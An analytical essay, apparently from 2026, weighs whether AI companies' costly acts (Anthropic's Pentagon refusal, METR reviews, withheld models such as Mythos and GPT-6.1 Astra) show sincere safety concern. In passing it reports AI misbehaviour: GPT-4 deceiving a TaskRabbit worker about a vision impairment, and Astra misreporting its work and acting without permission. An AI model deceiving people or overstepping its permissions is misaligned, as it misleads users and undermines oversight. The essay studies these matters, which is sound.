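The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its operations. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The court also said a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this dispute to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict critical technology can create a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

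Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The company's two limits existed only in its contract, and it could not see or shut down the models the military was using. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

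The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's motives. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had used the talks for its "own public relations".

#### What Anthropic could expect to lose

The contract was a small part of the cost. It was worth at most an average of $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic had reported earlier in February. The threatened ban was far more serious. Anthropic later told the federal court for the Northern District of California that the ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to make the harm sound large, but more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions.

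Hegseth made his threat two days before the refusal, so the danger was known at the time. Anthropic may still have doubted that he would carry it out. It was also odd to threaten to exclude a company as a security risk while considering whether to force it to supply the military. Suppose Anthropic expected a full ban to cost $3 billion, put the chance of one at 50%, and thought courts would block half the damage. Its expected loss would be $750 million, much less than the full $3 billion but several times the value of the contract.

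#### Which gains were predictable

The refusal brought Anthropic much attention and sympathy. On February 28, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges.

Anthropic could have foreseen some public support for its refusal, but not how much it received. Apple won praise in 2016 for refusing to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, but in a Pew survey at the time, 51 percent of Americans said Apple should comply and 38 percent said it should not. Hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which gave annoyed ChatGPT users a reason to switch. Anthropic could not have counted on that. Claude had also been gaining users since a Super Bowl advertisement earlier in the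 month, so the refusal doesn't explain all of that growth.

App downloads were also a poor substitute for the revenue at risk, because most of Anthropic's income came from businesses. Investors' approval was uncertain too. Axios noted in June that the company's legal duty to consider the public benefit could lead some investors to value its shares less, particularly if events like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that duty.

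The loyalty of Anthropic's staff was easier to predict. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Anthropic employed many people who had joined because of its stated principles, so giving in could have driven some of them away. If Anthropic expected giving in to cost it 5 percent of a year's revenue through departures and damaged trust, the loss would have been about $700 million, close to the $750 million it might have expected to lose by refusing. Even an insincere company might therefore have refused.

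Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, which suggests that these rivals did not expect to gain by resisting. But they had built their reputations less on safety, so they had less to lose by agreeing.

#### Evidence from before the dispute became public

Anthropic's earlier conduct is evidence against the Pentagon's claim that the company refused for publicity. Its military terms had always included the two limits, even when they attracted little attention. Amodei defended them in private emails to Michael from December 2025, before news coverage of the dispute began in January. Those emails weaken the publicity explanation but do not rule it out, since a company can hold a position privately and later see an advantage in defending it publicly. Amodei also discussed the same dangers in his January essay and in a February interview,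 while the talks continued.

The two limits that Anthropic kept could reflect either sincere concern or a wish for public approval. Killer robots and mass surveillance are grave dangers, so a sincere company might concede almost everything else to prevent them. They are also among the military uses of AI most likely to alarm the public, so a company looking for popular limits to defend might have picked the same two.

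An observer might estimate an 80 percent chance that a sincere company would have refused and a 35 percent chance that an insincere company in Anthropic's position would have. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2.3, which would raise the probability of sincerity from 50 percent to about 70 percent. Internal messages from the two days between Hegseth's threat and Amodei's refusal could change the estimate considerably, especially if they contained forecasts of new users or staff departures.

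#### The court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. On August 27 the Northern District of California set aside the designation under one law and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

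On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation 2–1. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

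A final victory for Anthropic would reduce its losses from the refusal, and a defeat would increase them, but neither would change what Amodei expected on February 26. The courts have not had to decide whether Anthropic was sincere. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny, but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why.

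## Which costs would deter an insincere company more than a sincere one?

Anthropic risked the same losses by refusing the Pentagon's terms whether or not it was sincere. The same is true of most sacrifices that AI companies point to, so outsiders judging a company's motives have to estimate private benefits they rarely know. Motives are easier to judge when an act harms an insincere company more than a sincere one. For example, a restaurant that lets inspectors into its kitchen at any hour has far more to lose if the kitchen is dirty than if it is clean.

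### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, which means giving up something at the start that it can't get back. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a president makes a threat on television that voters will remember.

Quek added two more types by sorting costs by timing and by whether they depend on the sender's later conduct. *Installment costs* fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. *Reducible costs* fall due now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. One of Quek's examples is a person who packs before threatening to move out, since the effort is wasted only if the person stays.

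The table shows a hypothetical AI example of each kind.

| | Owed whatever the company does next | Depends on whether the company keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | *Sunk cost:* a $100 million gift to a university safety laboratory | *Reducible cost:* a $100 million deposit that the company gets back if it runs the tests it promised |
| Paid later | *Installment cost:* a binding ten-year contract to fund outside monitoring of its data centers | *Tied-hands cost:* a $100 million penalty if it releases a model without the promised tests |

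Real acts usually combine several kinds of cost. A company that builds a testing center sinks money into construction and takes on years of salaries. It also makes its future tests cheaper, which saves money only if it runs them.

Costs that depend on later conduct can separate sincere companies from insincere ones at little expense to the sincere ones. Suppose a company promises to run tests that cost 60. A sincere company values the gain in safety at 50, and the promise brings either kind 40 in new business. Whether the promise separates the two kinds depends on the penalty for breaking it.

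| Penalty | Sincere company | Insincere company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Promises and runs the tests (+30) | Makes no promise, since it would lose at least 20 |
| 20 | Promises and runs the tests (+30) | Promises, skips the tests and pays the penalty (+20) |

The penalty of 100 keeps the insincere company from making the promise, and the sincere company never pays it. The penalty only works if it is more than 40, the value of the new business, and is likely to be imposed. If a company that breaks its promise has only a one in five chance of paying the 100, the penalty deters no more than a guaranteed penalty of 20. And if the promise brought in 70 instead of 40, even an insincere company would make it and run the tests, so the public would get the tests but learn nothing about the company's motives.

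Burning money works less well. Suppose a company could win the same 40 in business by publicly destroying cash. Both kinds of company would profit from destroying 30, and neither would profit from destroying 50. No amount would separate them, because burning money makes nobody safer and both companies value the new business equally. Burning money can work if a sincere company has more to gain from being believed, but for an AI company the opposite may be true, since a company that cares only about sales could value a reputation for safety more than one that also cares about other things.

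### What observers find convincing

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, each in one of four online experiments. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

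| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more credible only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds, a threat with a cost of 2 scored slightly below a free one, although the differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a small cost might not help because people may infer from a half-hearted signal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one. A high cost clearly helped in every experiment except the one on installment costs, where the improvement over a free threat was not statistically significant. Quek suspects that people discount future costs.

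The wording may explain part of the advantage of reducible costs. When the cost was 0, the tied-hands and reducible descriptions gave Country X the same incentives, yet participants rated the tied-hands threat 4.45 and the reducible threat 3.11. At a cost of 10, the ratings were almost equal. Reducible costs therefore produced the largest increase partly because their ratings started so low.

The experiments also measured only what observers believe. Country X was imaginary, so no participant could be right or wrong about it. In Quek's earlier experiment, published in 2016, some participants played the sender of a threat and others the receiver. Senders paid a sunk cost more often when Quek had given them more reason to fight, so paying it was evidence of their resolve. Receivers were just as likely to back down when the sender had not paid. The public could likewise ignore a sacrifice that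 is good evidence of an AI company's motives, or be persuaded by one that is poor evidence.

### CSET and the GPT-4 system card

CSET applied the same four categories to AI in 2023. Its tied-hands costs included public commitments to test models, and its sunk costs included large investments in testing facilities. Its installment costs included long-running verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers. Its reducible costs included investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine.

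These categories describe when a company incurs a cost, but not whether an insincere company would incur a larger one. Interpretability research, for example, can help a company find faults in its products, so an insincere company could recover its investment without keeping any promise about safety.

One of CSET's examples was the system card that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. The card described harmful answers from early versions of the model, and a test in which a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit agreed to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots after GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision. CSET counted as costs the time and money OpenAI spent on the card, and the risk that publicizing the model's faults might damage its reputation. But CSET thought the card had failed as a wider signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier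 had overshadowed it.

Of the two kinds of cost in CSET's account, admitting faults is better evidence of sincerity than the work of writing a system card. That work is about the same for a careless company as for a careful one, but admitting faults should hurt the careless company more because it has more of them to admit. However, OpenAI chose what to include in its card and could present many faults as problems it had already reduced. System cards have since become routine, and California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish safety information about their new frontier models. Publishing a card therefore no longer distinguishes one company from another, although an unusually damaging admission still might.

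### METR's review of Anthropic

A company has less control over what the public learns if it lets outsiders examine its work and publish their criticism. The team that ran the TaskRabbit test later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. One argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report was that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR gave its assessment of that argument on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

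The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's own account. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

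Anthropic took a commercial risk by allowing METR's review. The review came out six days before the company filed its prospectus, which warns that any safety controversy could seriously damage the business. But the risk was limited, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

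The veto makes published criticism better evidence of Anthropic's motives than published praise, because any company would allow praise. Suppose a sincere company would allow a review this critical with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.5, since a suppressed review might leak. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8, which would raise an observer's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50 to 64 percent. The reviewers' comments on the company's monitoring are evidence of how safe Anthropic's models are rather than of its motives, since a sincere company can have poor monitoring.

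Anthropic also had good reason to expect criticism. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anthropic kept working with METR afterward, which an insincere company looking for an easy endorsement would have been less likely to do.

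The August report contained damaging admissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expressed surprise that Anthropic had chosen to disclose so many of its mistakes. In one case, the company had run AI agents with access to sensitive resources and no monitoring or restrictions.

Working with METR is much weaker evidence of sincerity than allowing a harsh review, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

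### Who controls the evaluator?

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic gave up its veto. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

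These terms should deter a company with something to hide more than the old ones did. But METR began its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in August, before the announcement, under broader redaction rights that let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

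A sincere company that feared a race and an insincere one protecting its trade secrets would both want to keep the redacted information from rivals, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. They also reduce what Anthropic risked by giving METR access, because outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion.

METR's access still exposed a difference between what Anthropic said in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, but it was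 more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also withdrew one planned check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion. METR had intended to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. This division would be unusually good evidence of a company's priorities, because every chip used for safety research is unavailable for building better products. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for withdrawing the check, such as a lack of time or the difficulty of deciding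 what counts as safety work. If it had no such reason, the withdrawal should somewhat lower an observer's confidence in its sincerity.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and too close to Anthropic to act as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses payment from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Gyges also points to indirect funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

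These ties are a stronger reason to discount METR's favorable conclusions than to discount its criticisms, which a friendly evaluator would have preferred to soften. METR also disclosed that one member of the team assessing Anthropic's research had declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest had reviewed the person's work.

Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to government supervisors working inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR and can end its access, while a bank can't choose or remove its supervisors. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, yet any evaluator that wants to return depends on that company for access. METR has acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

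Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, so the arrangement constrains the company to some extent. Anthropic could still decide that the embarrassment was worth it, and would be most likely to do so when METR was about to find something serious. An insincere company would find it much harder to accept a contract that guaranteed access for several years and let someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

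Publishing the evidence behind an evaluation would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders can judge whether an evaluator is competent and tough only if they can see what it relied on. In the assessment of Anthropic's research, the redactions removed much of that protection.

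### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can expose problems that a small team of evaluators would miss. Suppose a company is hiding a hazard whose discovery would cost it 500. If protecting whistleblowers raises the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent, the protection costs the company an expected 200. A company with no such hazard pays almost nothing, apart from the cost of an occasional mistaken or malicious accusation.

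Whistleblower protection most directly deters companies with something to hide, which can include sincere ones, and it may not deter an insincere company with a clean record. Offering it is still some evidence of motive, because a sincere company benefits from learning about its hazards early, even when the news is embarrassing.

OpenAI's old exit papers, which threatened to take away employees' vested equity, had the opposite effect. In June 2024, a month after the papers became public, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

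The last request would do the most damage to a company with something to hide. An internal hotline would do little damage by comparison, since managers can receive a complaint and do nothing. An insincere company might even welcome one, because it could learn of a problem before journalists did.

The timing of such reforms also matters. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that some of the company's past exit agreements had restricted criticism. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The change removed a real obstacle to criticism, but an insincere company would probably have made it too, because the scandal at OpenAI had already shown how much such agreements could hurt a company.

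SB 53 has since made some protection compulsory. It forbids large AI developers in California to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel. Obeying the law is weak evidence of sincerity, so observers should look at what a company offers beyond it. For example, the law's protection against retaliation mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, and a company could extend it to all its staff and contractors.

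The value of any such promise also depends on who decides whether the company has broken it. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the company had earlier warned him for sending board members a memo about its poor security, and that the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the firing. Outsiders could not settle the question. A promise not to retaliate is worth more if a court or an independent arbitrator can decide such cases.

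### Promises that outsiders can score

Cotra argues that most of AI companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Vague promises suit an insincere company because no one can show that it broke them. A specific promise carries a tied-hands cost only if someone checks whether the company keeps it.

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments.

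Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if they found documents it had published before the end of 2024 showing that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases independently. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 scored zero.

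A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish information about only some of these matters, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. A company that guarded its models well and said nothing about it would have scored zero.

High scores are also weak evidence of sincerity. Every company reported what its models could do, which is ordinary advertising. Many got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound because their models produced neither. Meta's work with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for such steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter standard.

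The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Members may care more about safety, but they are also among the largest AI developers and can afford staff to write public reports. OpenAI's first place is another reason for caution, because the scores covered 2024, when the public learned of its exit papers, and one of the five indicators it missed was giving enough power to the teams responsible for trust and safety.

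A few indicators were more demanding. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. A company that has neglected dangerous abilities risks more by letting officials look for them. But the agreements were voluntary, and good relations with the government have commercial value.

The larger weakness is that the White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for monitoring compliance. Companies that scored below 50 percent faced only bad publicity, which few customers are likely to have noticed. Signing immediately let each company appear beside the president's administration as a responsible developer. Insincere companies therefore had little reason not to sign, which may be why the list included companies with such different records.

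A company can also escape a specific promise by rewriting it. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, and it faced criticism but no fine. SB 53 goes further than the White House did by making large developers liable if they break the safety frameworks they publish. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every 11 minutes at its mid-2026 revenue rate of $47 billion a year.

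Companies also decide which of their promises the law can enforce. According to a list by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A sincere company might also fear that a court would punish it for an honest mistake. But if Anthropic expects to keep the stronger promises in its main policy, it would lose little by putting more of them in the enforceable document, while an insincere company would lose much more.

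## What do models held back from release show?

Few of the sacrifices that AI companies point to involve an enforceable promise. The most common sacrifice is to finish a model and then decline to release it. A company that does this can lose sales from a model it has already paid to build. Its net loss depends on whether it had anything to sell, how soon it released a substitute, and what it gained from the attention. Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 was not publicly known for nearly a year, but the three cases below all made news immediately.

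### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with unusually fluent paragraphs. The company released only a small version at first, saying that people could use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI lost almost no revenue by delaying GPT-2's release. It did not sell access to a language model until 2020, and it would otherwise have given GPT-2 away, as laboratories usually did at the time. The delay mainly hurt its reputation among researchers, some of whom had joined the field's leading laboratories because they could publish freely there. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists.

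The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity had some basis. The company had briefed journalists before the announcement, and headlines around the world described a program too dangerous to release. Less than a month later, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and began looking for large investors. But techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* attributes the decision to withhold the model to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who also defended it publicly. That team wasn't responsible for finding investors, although the company's leaders could have overruled the team.

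The feared misuse of GPT-2 did not appear. In August 2019 two recent graduates trained and published a copy of the full model for about $50,000, and in November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Hindsight makes a harmless outcome look more predictable than it was, so this doesn't show that the danger was invented. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious for the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead who had worked on the release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but argued that this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

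OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 is weak evidence of its motives, mainly because the company gave up so little. But the full release in November counts against the suspicion that OpenAI used safety as an excuse to keep the technology for itself.

### Mythos Preview and Fable

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026, was a far more valuable product. It had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. Through a program of the same name, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

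The public got a comparable model nine weeks later, on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new restricted version. When someone asks Fable for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, it passes the request to an older, less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic admitted that these safeguards would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

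Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with critics who saw the quick release as a sign that the April warning was marketing. But WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying in April that its eventual goal was to "enable our users to safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and releasing Fable with safeguards was consistent with that goal. Still, Anthropic gave up only nine weeks of general sales rather than a whole product.

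Someone soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The federal government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company had to disable both Fable and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. A successor, Fable 5.1, went on general sale on September 1, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

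### Other reasons to withhold Mythos

Even a company with no concern for safety could have had good reasons to restrict Mythos. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) first cites exclusivity, which it calls a powerful marketing tool. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned America's largest banks to discuss the danger.

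Withholding Mythos drew more attention than most advertising campaigns do, but an ordinary launch of Anthropic's most capable model would also have made headlines, and millions of people could have tried it. Only the extra attention from withholding the model counts as a reason to withhold it. Anthropic could not have kept quiet about Mythos either, because news of it had leaked on March 26, as Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) notes.

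Computing power was scarce, and Anthropic had recently limited how much customers could use Claude. It charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6, its best public model. If that price reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic may not have been able to serve everyone who wanted it. When Fable arrived in June, it cost only twice as much as an Opus model, which fits with Anthropic needing time to make such models cheaper to run. But Anthropic also offered its partners $100 million of free use, which it would not have done if it were only trying to save computing power.

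Restricting a model also makes it harder to copy. In February Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale" efforts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Keeping Mythos private prevented rivals from training on its answers for nine weeks, and Fable's safeguards include a filter for requests that seek answers for this purpose.

Finally, restricting access to a model keeps other companies from building coding tools around it, which may push customers toward the developer's own tools. This explanation fits Mythos less well, because Glasswing's partners could use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

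Taken alone, the security case for holding Mythos back is strong. In one test, the model took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic gave early access to organizations that could repair such flaws, and the version it later sold to the public lacked the abilities it had warned about. But Anthropic protected the model poorly. According to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day it was announced. This was a failure of competence, and a sincere company could have made the same mistake.

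Anthropic might have feared attacks on banks, lacked the chips to serve everyone, and welcomed the headlines, all at the same time. One of Fable's safeguards shows how closely safety and commercial motives can coincide. Anthropic planned to secretly weaken the model when people used it to develop rival language models, saying this would avoid speeding up less careful developers. After criticism, it agreed to tell users when this safeguard applied. Stratechery describes the company as sincere about safety but calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that its safety policies are also good for business.

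### What did withholding Mythos cost?

A rough calculation shows what an observer would need to know. It covers the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the release of Fable, and rests on these assumptions:

- Anthropic's revenue ran at $30 billion a year during the period, between the $14 billion rate it reported in February and the $47 billion rate of mid-2026. That makes about $5.2 billion in nine weeks.
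- Half of any extra revenue would have been profit.
- A general release in April would have raised sales by 2, 10 or 25 percent during those weeks, after allowing for the shortage of computing power.
- Glasswing cost Anthropic $54 million. This assumes that partners used all their free credits, which cost half their list price to supply, and includes the $4 million in donations.
- Nine weeks of protection from copying was worth $50 million.
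- The extra attention that came from withholding the model raised sales over the following year by 0.1, 1 or 4 percent, starting from the $47 billion rate.

The table gives the net cost to Anthropic in millions of dollars. A minus sign means that the company gained by withholding the model.

| Extra sales from a general release | Attention adds 0.1% to next year's sales | Attention adds 1% | Attention adds 4% |
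|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | −180 | −880 |
| 10% | 240 | 30 | −680 |
| 25% | 630 | 420 | −290 |

The results range from a loss of $630 million to a gain of $880 million. Whether Anthropic lost or gained usually depends on the value of the attention. Withholding Mythos lost money in every row if the attention added only 0.1 percent to the next year's sales, and made money in every row if it added 4 percent. In the middle row, Anthropic breaks even when attention adds about 1.1 percent.

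The effect on investors could matter more than the effect on customers. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic announced on May 28 that it was raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If withholding Mythos made investors value the company 1 percent more highly than an ordinary launch would have, it saved existing shareholders about $600 million, because the company issued fewer shares to raise the same money. That saving would turn every figure in the table except one into a gain. But an ordinary launch might have impressed investors even more, since it would have brought in sales.

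The bottom row probably overstates what Anthropic gave up. If criminals had used an unrestricted Mythos to attack banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and perhaps an order to shut the model down. The government's reaction to Fable, which had safeguards, suggests that if Anthropic had released Mythos without them in April, it might not have stayed available for long. Anthropic couldn't have foreseen that reaction in April, but it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to expect little patience from the government.

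Under the middle assumptions, an insincere company would have had almost no financial reason to prefer releasing Mythos or withholding it. An observer might then estimate a 50 percent chance that such a company would have withheld it, and a 95 percent chance that a sincere one would have. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, which would raise the observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity from 50 to about 66 percent. Internal forecasts from early April of the sales a general release would bring, or of the attention a restricted one would attract, could change this estimate a lot.

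### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld its model for a less flattering reason. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on September 28, 2026, that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for launch in October. The model could complete harder tasks without human help than OpenAI's earlier models, but it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

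OpenAI never released that version, but customers soon had a better one. The company published a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

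The lost revenue was probably modest for a company of OpenAI's size. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, so OpenAI gave up only two to seven weeks of the extra sales an improved version would have brought. For every $10 billion of annual revenue, a 5 percent increase in sales would have been worth about $67 million over seven weeks. OpenAI also kept most of the value of its development spending. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6.

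The decision had other drawbacks. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to show something new.

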